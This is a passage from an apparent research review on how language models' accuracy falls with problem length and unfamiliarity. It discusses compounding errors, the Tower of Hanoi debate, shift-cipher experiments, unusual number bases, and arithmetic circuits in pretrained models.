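The last method is the chaining shortcut. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on shuffled premises, and this shortcut would explain why premise order barely affected the model on problems without subtracted variables.

The type of wrong answer can help distinguish the two order-sensitive methods. A model that reads a badly ordered list carefully but only once should stop too soon and conclude that there is no proof. A model that always uses the next rule would have to invent a missing fact. With 12 useful rules, no distracting rules and a τ of 0, GPT-3.5-turbo wrongly answered that there was no proof on 55% of problems and invented facts on 34.5%. PaLM wrongly answered that there was no proof on only 2% and invented facts on 21.5%. These errors suggest that the two models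 have different weaknesses, although both did worse when the order changed.

Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their test allows a shortcut that ignores the order of the premises. Their question is always about the two people at the ends of the line. The person at the front appears in only one premise, which places that person ahead of someone else. A model can therefore answer from that premise alone, wherever it appears. Questions about two people in the middle would prevent this, because each of them is ahead of one neighbour and behind another.

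An earlier version of the test accidentally contained another shortcut. It shuffled the premises but listed everyone's names in the order of the line. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that the researchers trained on such problems, scored at least 99% at every length up to 2,048 people. When they shuffled the names too, it scored about 62%, only five points more than before the training, so its earlier success had come largely from the list of names.

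Even a model that answers correctly in every order may represent the order internally. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models chains of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 in 50 different orders. The activations of more accurate models tended to distinguish the orders more clearly. The correlation was as high as 0.86 for two-step chains, but the evidence for three-step chains was inconclusive after Tao adjusted for model size. The measure may reflect where the rules appeared in the text rather than anything the models used to solve the problems.

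## Accuracy against problem length: accumulated noise or a faulty method

Language models usually do worse on longer problems, even when the extra steps only repeat the same operation. One explanation is that the model has a sound method but makes occasional mistakes, which add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, would solve 90% of ten-step problems but only 37% of hundred-step ones. Another explanation is that the method itself is faulty, in a way that short problems rarely expose.

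### Signs of pattern matching

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued that models fail on longer problems because their method is faulty. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing two neighbours. Dynamic programming solves the list problem efficiently by working out the best total for each shorter stretch of the list and reusing it. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right.

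After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but did far worse on larger ones, even when its training included worked solutions. We would expect a general method with occasional errors to lose accuracy more gradually.

Dziri and colleagues also broke each calculation into its intermediate results and checked how often the same partial calculations appeared in the training data. Those from problems the model solved appeared much more often than those from problems it got wrong. They conclude that models match parts of a problem to calculations in the training data. But partial calculations that are common in training may also be easier, which could produce the same pattern.

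The written working provides stronger evidence. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working. Following the steps would normally carry such a mistake into the answer, so the model must have reached many of these answers another way. Its wrong answers often had the right first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication.

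### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues' other argument doesn't depend on pattern matching. Suppose a model applies the same operation *n* times. Each time, it has a probability ε of turning a right result into a wrong one, and a probability of at most *c* of getting from a wrong result back to the right one by luck. If *sₙ* is the probability of being right after *n* steps, then

*sₙ* ≤ (1 − ε)*sₙ₋₁* + *c*(1 − *sₙ₋₁*)

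This upper limit falls exponentially towards *c*/(*c* + ε). If ε is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, the limit approaches 9%. If both are 1%, it approaches 50%, so even a modest ability to recover makes a large difference. When recovery is negligible, accuracy is (1 − ε)^*n*.

The same argument applies to a careful person adding a long column of figures, so it can't support the claim that models match patterns. It is a rival explanation for the falling accuracy. Evidence for pattern matching has to come from elsewhere, such as mistakes in the models' intermediate steps.

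### The Tower of Hanoi

The dispute became much more public when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, collapse on hard puzzles. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small versions but began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon fell to almost zero.

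Some of this suddenness comes from measuring difficulty in disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant 1% chance of a mistake on each move would make accuracy fall steeply.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy with a 1% risk per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) also treats growing solution length as one of three properties that limit what models can learn about such puzzles, and links it to compounding errors.

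Besides the curve, Shojaee and colleagues found that the models wrote shorter chains of thought past the point of collapse, although they had room for longer ones. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help, which Shojaee and colleagues see as a further sign of weak reasoning. But we would also expect this result if the models had already learned the procedure and made mistakes carrying it out.

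The position of the first mistake is harder to explain by slips alone. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the solution for ten disks. If the risk of a slip were the same on every move, Claude should have got about equally far in both puzzles. If each figure is an average over the 25 or so attempts at each size, the difference is unlikely to be luck. Claude may have switched to a different method for the larger puzzle, checked its moves less, or found it harder to keep track of twelve disks.

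### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiments mostly measured how much the models could or would write. A move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about twelve disks. Since the models failed well before that, Lawsen argued that they were choosing to stop early, and cited a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

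In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. A decision to shorten the answer would not explain a wrong move that early. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, so it always chose the most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks.

Lawsen found that several models could write a correct program for fifteen disks, though in only a few trials. This is good evidence that they knew the procedure but weaker evidence that they could carry it out, because the program is a few lines long and the solution has 32,767 moves.

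A more serious problem affected the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted the models' answers to these versions as failures. The revised paper drops these versions and notes that most models already failed the three-pair version, which takes only 11 crossings.

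Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle has a long but repetitive solution, because one pair can ferry the others across in 197 crossings. The smaller ones require more searching, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

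The same researchers asked Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at about eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't fully explain the failures. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing, which looks more like a failure to plan than a series of slips.

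### Supplying the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of many common words, each with a number. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total, without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs.

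If the chance of getting a step right is always *p*, accuracy falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. It reaches 50% after 69 steps when *p* is 99%, and after 693 steps when *p* is 99.9%. When models could reason first and received all the words at once, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, those results would correspond to error rates of about 0.01% and 0.05% per step. Two models may therefore use the same method but handle very different lengths because one is slightly more reliable at each step.

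However, the error rate was not constant. Models became less accurate at later turns, partly because the conversation was longer and partly because it contained their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed the effect of these mistakes by editing the models' earlier answers. The more answers they made wrong, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem.

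This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, can't explain why error-free runs become rarer, because it begins only after the first mistake. It matters more when a model has a chance to recover, because further mistakes make it less likely to get back to the right answer.

### A formula for accumulated noise

*A model of errors in transformers*, by Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli, offers a more precise account of how a sound method might fail. It makes four assumptions:

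1. On a given task and prompt, the model behaves like a small transformer whose settings are slightly different from those of a perfect solver. These settings stay the same at every length.
2. The differences push the model's internal result away from the correct one. The model writes a wrong token only when this error exceeds a fixed threshold.
3. The largest error in a solution has *q* independent components, each of them normally distributed around zero.
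4. The variance of each component grows with the length *c* in proportion to *c*^2α.

The second assumption resembles Wen and colleagues' account of addition, in which noise causes a mistake only if it pushes the carry estimate across a boundary. The error is fixed for a given input, so the noise does not come from random sampling, and removing random sampling from DeepSeek-R1 doesn't count against this explanation.

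The value of α depends on whether the small errors tend to cancel. If they are unrelated, their total grows like the square root of the length, and α is ½. If they all push the same way, the total grows in proportion to the length, and α is 1. Together, the assumptions give

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*^2α)) / Γ(*q*/2)

where γ(*s*, *x*) is the integral of *t*^(*s*−1)*e*^(−*t*) from 0 to *x*, and Γ(*s*) is the same integral taken to infinity. The parameter *r* measures the noise relative to the threshold. Raju and Netrapalli interpret *q* as the number of directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong, and they set α to 1.

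With *q* = 2, we can picture the error as a dart that misses the centre of a target by random amounts horizontally and vertically. The answer is right if the dart lands inside a circle of fixed size, and the throws become more scattered as the problem gets longer. The formula then simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²))

When the scatter is small, nearly every dart lands well inside the circle, so a little more scatter makes no difference. Once the scatter is about as wide as the circle, accuracy falls quickly. The table uses *r* = 0.0001 and compares the result with independent errors whose rate was chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

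| Length | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

The same noise process operates at every length, but someone who tested only lengths 50 and 200 might conclude that the model's reasoning had collapsed between them.

On very long problems, accuracy is higher under accumulated noise than under independent errors. When *x* is small, *e*^(−*t*) is close to 1 throughout the integral, so γ(*s*, *x*) is approximately *x*^*s*/*s*. Here *s* is *q*/2 and *x* is proportional to *c*^(−2α), so accuracy falls in proportion to *c*^(−α*q*). The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2α*q*, twice the correct value, but an equation in its appendix agrees with this derivation. With *q* = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length of a very long problem divides accuracy by four, whereas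 the exponent in the main text would imply sixteen. At length 2,000, accuracy would be 0.25% under accumulated noise and 0.01% under independent errors.

### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding, the list problem from *Faith and Fate*, the Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, binary addition, ordinary addition, and addition by a prescribed procedure. The formula fitted well in most cases, with some systematic deviations, but a formula that assumed the same independent risk of error for every output token did not. *AI-rithmetic* had found that close-carry errors were roughly independent, but it compared positions within similar sums rather than accuracy at different lengths.

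Raju and Netrapalli's Tower of Hanoi test always used ten disks and varied only how many moves the model had to write. The prompt explained how to find each move, and the disks had scrambled labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still fell steeply, to about 60% at 34 moves for DeepSeek, 62 moves for Flash and 115 moves for Pro, according to the fitted values. They attribute the fall to accumulated noise, since the models did not have to find a solution.

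The fitted values of *q* are harder to explain. For Flash, *q* was 9.5 for binary addition and 1.5 for ordinary addition, and for DeepSeek it was 5.2 and 2.3. We might expect *q* to be smaller for binary addition, because a binary digit can be wrong in only one way and a decimal digit in nine. So *q* may not mean what Raju and Netrapalli suggest, even if the formula describes the curves well.

The fits also don't show whether the small errors cancel or reinforce one another. α = ½ and α = 1 fitted equally well when averaged over all tasks and models. Raju and Netrapalli chose 1 because it gave smaller values of *q*, which they found easier to interpret.

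If models fail because they attend to the wrong digits, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash turn each number into a polynomial, so that every digit came with a power of *x* marking its place. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with the ordinary one. This supports their explanation, but the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication and included an instruction to check the conversions carefully.

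### When the method changes with length

The formula's one clear failure was on ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods at different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. The model's accuracy did follow the formula when they prescribed a single method. Their prompt for this left out the word "addition" to avoid triggering a method the model had already learned.

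The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Pro's *q* was 0.56 and a fractional number of directions below one has no obvious meaning. The formula also predicts a gradual decline from the start when *q* is this low, instead of a plateau followed by a steep fall. Flash and DeepSeek had values above 3 on the same task. Comparing Pro's written reasoning on ordinary sums of different lengths would be a more direct test of whether it switched methods.

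### Different mechanisms with the same curve

Raju and Netrapalli reject the assumption that errors are independent, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues based a proposed law on it in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (December 2025). They suggested that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy should be exp(−λκ), where κ is the smallest number of elementary steps that solves the problem and λ is a constant for each model. Since κ is usually impossible to calculate, they tested two consequences of the law. Accuracy should never rise as problems get more complex, and the chance of solving both of two unrelated problems should be the product of the chances of solving each. For example, a model with accuracies of 80% and 70% on two problems should solve both 56% of the time.

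Most of the models they tested roughly met the first condition but not the second. The first is a weak test because almost any falling curve meets it. The second can distinguish the law from accumulated noise. In the example with *q* = 2, two problems of length 50 would have a joint accuracy of 96% under the law, but 63% if noise built up across both as it does in one problem of length 100.

Several explanations can fit the same accuracy scores exactly. Suppose a model scores 98%, 63% and 22% at lengths 50, 100 and 200, as in the noise example. Independent errors could produce these scores if the risk per step depended on the length of the whole problem and was 0.04%, 0.46% and 0.75% at the three lengths. The scores could also come from a model whose risk per step starts at the same level in every problem and rises as the text gets longer, reaching 0.3% at step 50 and 1.2% at step 100.

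The position of the first mistake would distinguish these last two models. On problems of length 200, the model whose risk depends on total length would get through the first 50 steps without a mistake 69% of the time, compared with 98% for the model that gradually becomes less reliable. Claude's early failure with twelve disks looks more like the model whose risk depends on total length.

A faulty method can also produce the same accuracy curve as independent errors. In Lin and colleagues' chained sums, chaining the numbers works only when no variable is subtracted, so its accuracy falls by about a quarter with each extra step. Apart from lucky answers, a step-by-step model that failed at random on a quarter of the steps after the first would have the same accuracy at every length. Among problems of the same length, however, chaining would fail only on those with a subtracted variable, while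 random failures would be equally common with or without one.

A model's internals can also provide evidence about its method. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count up to 20 short records scattered through a long text. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, models that answered at once typically scored 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Models that first wrote a chain of thought stayed accurate for much larger counts. Attention patterns in two of the models suggested different methods. These models attended to many records at once when they answered immediately, but usually found the records one by one when they wrote a chain of thought.

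Shan and colleagues modelled the second method as a series of independent steps, each with a risk of error that depends on the length of the text. They tried five formulas for that risk. Three predicted accuracy about equally well at lengths left out of the fitting, with typical errors of 5 percentage points, so the data did not show which formula was right.

Shan and colleagues fitted all five to texts of up to 20,000 tokens and used them to predict accuracy on texts of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens. All five did badly. Even the best was typically wrong by 44 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B. Some of Qwen's failures on the longest texts had little to do with counting. When it used a chain of thought on 100,000-token texts containing just one record, it failed 16 times out of 30. In 12 of those failures it reached its output limit before answering, and in nine of the 12 it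 had been repeating the same phrases.

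## Separating difficulty from familiarity

Longer problems are usually rarer. People write 3 + 4 far more often than 3,847 + 4,296, so a language model sees many more sums like the first during training. If its accuracy falls as the numbers grow, the extra steps may be causing the errors, or the model may have fewer memorized answers to recall. This confound was present in both Dziri and colleagues' study of partial calculations and Lin and colleagues' study of chained sums.

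To separate difficulty from familiarity, researchers need a task in which some hard problems are common and some easy ones are rare. Shift ciphers, a simple kind of code, nearly meet this requirement.

### Decoding a shift cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 3, "dog" becomes "grj", and we decode it by moving each letter back three places. With a shift of 25, "dog" becomes "cnf". Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so it is quicker to decode "cnf" by moving each letter forward one place. Decoding a shift of *n* this way takes *n* or 26 − *n* steps per letter, whichever is smaller, so a shift of 13 takes the most.

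But 13 is also by far the most common shift in web text, because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimated how common each shift is by searching a large collection of web text for phrases such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher" and checking the matches by hand. After 13, the most common shifts were 1, the obvious first example, and 3, which Julius Caesar used.

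| | Common online | Rare online |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps | 1, 3 | 2, 25 |
| Many steps | 13 | 12, 14 |

The researchers had GPT-4 decode sentences in shift ciphers without writing any working. It got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with a shift of 2 than with either 1 or 3. It also scored at least 50% with a shift of 13, and below 3% with every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. When it answered without working, GPT-4 seems to have relied on familiarity with particular ciphers.

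### What each account predicts

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked whether this changes when models write out their working. They considered several explanations, more than one of which could be true at once. The table shows roughly what some of them predict for a seven-letter word. The predictions for the two counting methods assume an illustrative 2% chance of error at each step.

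| Account | Shift of 1 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting back, with slips | 87% | 65% | 18% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Counting the shorter way, with slips | 87% | 65% | 18% | 16% | 43% | 87% |
| Memorisation | High | High | Low | Highest | Low | Low |

Models may also favour likely answers. If the decoded letters are S, T, A, Z, a model might write "stay" because it is much more common than "staz". This would raise accuracy when the right answer is a common word and lower it when the right answer is nonsense, whatever the shift.

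To test this, Prabhakar and colleagues made seven-letter strings that GPT-4 receives as two tokens, so that differences in token boundaries could not explain the results. They sorted the strings into five groups by the probability that GPT-2 gave them. The most probable group included "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable included "xcbrouw". They then encoded 100 strings from each group with all 25 shifts.

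### Noisy reasoning with some memorisation

GPT-4 scored 0% on most shifts when it answered without writing out its steps. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%. Accuracy generally fell as the shift increased from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered as the shift approached 25. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends, and all three models did better when the answer was a common word. The models' accuracy therefore reflects noisy counting through the alphabet in the shorter direction, memorisation and a preference for likely answers.

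Prabhakar and colleagues checked this with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several features jointly affect the chance of a right answer:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*I* + *b*₂*O* + *b*₃*F* + *b*₄*n* + *b*₅ min(*n*, 26 − *n*)

Here *P* is the probability that GPT-4 decodes a string correctly, *I* and *O* are the log probabilities of the coded text and the answer, *F* is how often the shift appears online, and *n* is the shift. Each coefficient estimates the effect of one feature when the others stay the same. Every feature except the probability of the coded text had a highly significant effect.

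That significance probably overstates the evidence for memorisation. The regression used 12,500 answers, but they came from only 25 shifts, only three of which are common. Two of those three, 1 and 3, are also easy. The main evidence for memorisation in this experiment is therefore the peak at 13, as Prabhakar and colleagues recognise.

The peak at a shift of 13 could appear even in a model that had never seen that popular cipher. GPT-4 sometimes moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction. This gives a wrong letter with every shift except 13, because moving 13 places forward or back leads to the same letter. A model that went the wrong way on 10% of letters would decode all seven letters correctly at most 48% of the time with other shifts, but this mistake would not lower its accuracy at 13.

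We can test this explanation against counts that Prabhakar and colleagues give for two shifts. They compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its working with the word it gave as its answer. Each row below covers 100 strings.

| Shift and type of answer | All letters right in the working | Final answer right | Final answer right despite a wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common word | 26 | 53 | 34 |
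| 13, common word | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4 could often repair a mistake with common words by guessing the word. It couldn't do that with nonsense, yet it recovered from 19 of 84 faulty attempts at a shift of 13, compared with 1 of 79 at a shift of 4. Confusion about direction doesn't explain this, because these attempts already contained wrong letters. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had a second, memorised route from the coded text straight to the answer, and these counts are good evidence for that.

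The letters in the working are harder to interpret. They were less accurate at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4, as noisy counting predicts, but a constant risk per step would have cut the success rate from about 24% to 1%, and it fell only to 16%. Memorisation might have helped with the letters too, or GPT-4 might have benefited because shifting by 13 gives the same letter in either direction. Prabhakar and colleagues write that the letters were generally more accurate than the final answers across all shifts, but this is true of only one of these four rows.

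GPT-4 did almost perfectly when the task used sequences of numbers instead of letters. Prabhakar and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4 had the reasoning ability that decoding requires. But the number version lets a model subtract 13 in one operation instead of counting through the alphabet, and it contains no words to guess. Switching to numbers therefore changes the method a model can use as well as the familiarity of the material.

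Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that chain of thought in these models reflected memorisation together with "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning". The fall and rise on either side of 13 support the reasoning part, since neither memorisation nor a preference for common words would produce this pattern. A transcript in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the probabilistic part. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". It decoded the second nonsense word correctly but turned the first into an English word, answering "ranker zlmqwe".

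### Later reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

Familiarity with the shift mattered less for o1 than for earlier models. On the most probable sentences, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13. McCoy and colleagues suspected a ceiling effect, so they tried less probable sentences, and o1 then did better with 13. It also wrote far more reasoning tokens for 12, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. A shift of 12 takes one step fewer than a shift of 13, so the number of steps can't explain the difference, although a mistake about direction would again matter only with 12.

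By early 2025, the original test had become too easy for the best models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the most probable strings from Prabhakar and colleagues, with 25 for each shift. With a simple request to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44%, GPT-4o scored 80%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 94% and 98%, depending on how long it reasoned. At its best, o3-mini made only ten mistakes across all 25 shifts, too few to form an error profile. The test also left out the nonsense strings, so it couldn't show whether o3-mini still favoured likely answers. Collecting enough mistakes from newer models would probably require longer messages and less probable text.

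### Common and rare numbers

Another approach is to keep the operation the same and compare common numbers with rare ones. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) did this with early GPT-style models whose training text was public. On tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion, the models were more accurate on problems with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth.

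But common numbers also tend to be small and round. Multiplying by 20 takes less work than multiplying by 87, so some of that gap may reflect difficulty.

*Embers of Autoregression* controls for size in a test where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to count the words or letters in a list. The test compared twelve numbers that are much more common in web text than their neighbours, such as 30, with the two numbers on either side of each, such as 28, 29, 31 and 32. The average size was the same, but both models did better when the answer was a common number. However, all twelve common numbers are multiples of five. A model that estimated the count and rounded it would get 30 right and 29 wrong, so the result may reflect a tendency to give round answers rather than better counting.

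The same researchers also compared the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, 9/5 × *x* + 32, with 7/5 × *x* + 31, which has the same form but no well-known use. Both models did significantly better on the temperature formula, whether the researchers matched the inputs or the answers. The two formulas require the same number of operations, but a model may have memorised particular temperature conversions without being any better at the calculation.

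### Unusual number bases

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave models familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in a base other than 10. They also ran a separate comprehension check on the altered rules. The models did much worse on the altered tasks, with or without a chain of thought, even when they passed the check. They still usually did better than chance, so some of their ability wasn't tied to the familiar version.

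In base 7, the columns are worth 1, 7 and 49 instead of 1, 10 and 100, and a column carries when it reaches 7. The procedure for adding is otherwise unchanged, and carries are about as common. To add 66 and 50, we write 6 in the units column. In the next column, 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one seven and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1 to get 146.

A model may instead do the addition in base 10. In a transcript from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a reasoning model converts 66 and 50 to 48 and 35, adds them to get 83, and converts the result back to 146. The three conversions are extra calculations that the model has to get right, so the unfamiliar base also makes the problem longer.

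In an unfamiliar base, a model may also give the base-10 sum by mistake. For example, 66 + 50 is 116 in base 10, and 116 is also a valid base-7 number. A model that ignored the base would still get about 24% of random two-digit base-7 sums right, because no column in those sums reaches 7. Researchers could separate the causes by checking how many wrong answers are the base-10 sum, and whether accuracy is higher on problems where the two bases give the same answer.

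Unusual number bases don't cause errors in every model. In one experiment from *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini solved all the puzzles, whatever the base.

### New symbols for digits

Yan and colleagues kept base 10 but replaced the digits with letters (u for 0, d for 1, a for 2 and so on). The prompt listed all 55 sums of two symbols and worked through two examples column by column. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% with ordinary digits to 7.5% with letters, and GPT-4o's fell from 93% to 10%. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, fell less, from 99% to 56%. Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by matching familiar patterns instead of applying a rule.

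Several other things changed along with the symbols. The model had to look up each sum in a long list, letters may divide into tokens differently from digits, and the instructions were different. In a separate test with ordinary digits, spelling out the rules of column addition lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying from 74% to between 38% and 55%, depending on the prompt. Some of the drop with letters may therefore come from the instructions.

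Another comparison suggests that unfamiliar symbols are less of a problem than familiar ones with new meanings. Yan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B sums in which digits stood for other digits, such as 1 for 0.

| Digits in each number | Ordinary digits | Letters for digits | Digits for other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 85% | 55% | 1% |
| 4–6 | 79% | 24% | 0% |
| 7–9 | 74% | 9% | 0% |
| 10–12 | 72% | 4% | 0% |
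| 13–16 | 68% | 2% | 0% |
| 18–20 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |

The digits are far more familiar to the model than the new letter code, yet it did worst when the digits had new meanings. Its errors there seem to come from its training interfering with the new rule, not just from a lack of practice.

The column for letters resembles the profile of a step-by-step algorithm. A model that got each digit right 75% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 58%, 24%, 10%, 4%, 2% and 0.4%. No constant success rate fits the column for ordinary digits, where accuracy falls much more slowly. Qwen may therefore have followed the worked examples for letters and used another method for digits. If so, its failure with letters is weak evidence about how it normally adds. The close fit needs to be replicated, however, because in another test in the same paper this model scored 29% on the shortest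 sums and almost zero on longer ones.

*Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a more tightly controlled test of whether symbols with distracting meanings make the task harder. Every prompt uses one of the same five additions and the same layout, and only the dictionary of symbols changes. A difference in results between two dictionaries therefore cannot come from the arithmetic or the instructions, although it could come from how the new symbols are split into tokens. Five sums are also too few to show how errors vary with carries or length.

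### Crossing the features

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by crossing the features, which means testing every combination of them. In the simplest case, they test easy common problems, easy rare ones, hard common ones and hard rare ones. If they test only easy common problems and hard rare ones, no statistical method can separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity.

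In the shift ciphers, the number of places back and the number of places in the shorter direction are uncorrelated across all 25 shifts, so a regression can estimate both effects. For shifts 1 to 13 the two numbers are identical, so an experiment limited to those shifts could not show whether a model counts back or in the shorter direction, however many words it used.

Features that are strongly but not perfectly correlated cause a milder version of this problem. Statisticians measure it with the variance inflation factor,

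VIF = 1/(1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features account for. If *R*² is 90%, the VIF is 10, and researchers need about ten times as much data to estimate that feature's effect as precisely as if it were uncorrelated with the others.

*Embers of Autoregression* encountered this problem in a task where models had to repair sentences such as "In box the there was key a." The probabilities of the original and repaired sentences both had variance inflation factors above 10, so the regression could not show which of them affected accuracy. Separating them required a new experiment, in which models sometimes repaired scrambled sentences and sometimes scrambled normal ones. GPT-4 scored 62% and 83% on the two versions where the answer was a normal sentence, but 57% and 5% on the two that started with a normal sentence. This suggests that the probability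 of the answer mattered more. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect of the starting sentence, because no version had two normal sentences or two scrambled ones.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) crossed their features more fully, although they were studying repeated attempts rather than familiarity. They gave eight reasoning models 50 problems for every combination of base (7 or 10), operation (addition or multiplication) and length (one to ten digits). This design can show whether accuracy falls faster with length in base 7 than in base 10, but not whether a faster fall comes from unfamiliarity or from the extra work of converting between bases, because both change with the base. To separate these two causes, researchers would also need to vary whether the model converts, for example by telling it to add directly in base 7 and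 checking its working to see whether it did.

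## Evidence from inside pretrained models

Li and colleagues could classify their small models because they had predicted what each candidate algorithm should look like inside the model. Researchers who study the internals of a pretrained language model have no such predictions, so they look for the components that affect the answer and then try to work out what those components compute.

### Neurons for ranges and remainders

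Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* for short calculations such as 226 − 68, mainly in Llama3-8B, which writes each answer as a single token.

The researchers replaced each component's activations with those from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards that problem's answer. Only a few attention heads mattered, and they copied the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign. The later feed-forward layers, which process each token's activations separately, then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score for the right answer. About 200 neurons (single units) in each of these later layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough to produce the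 answer.

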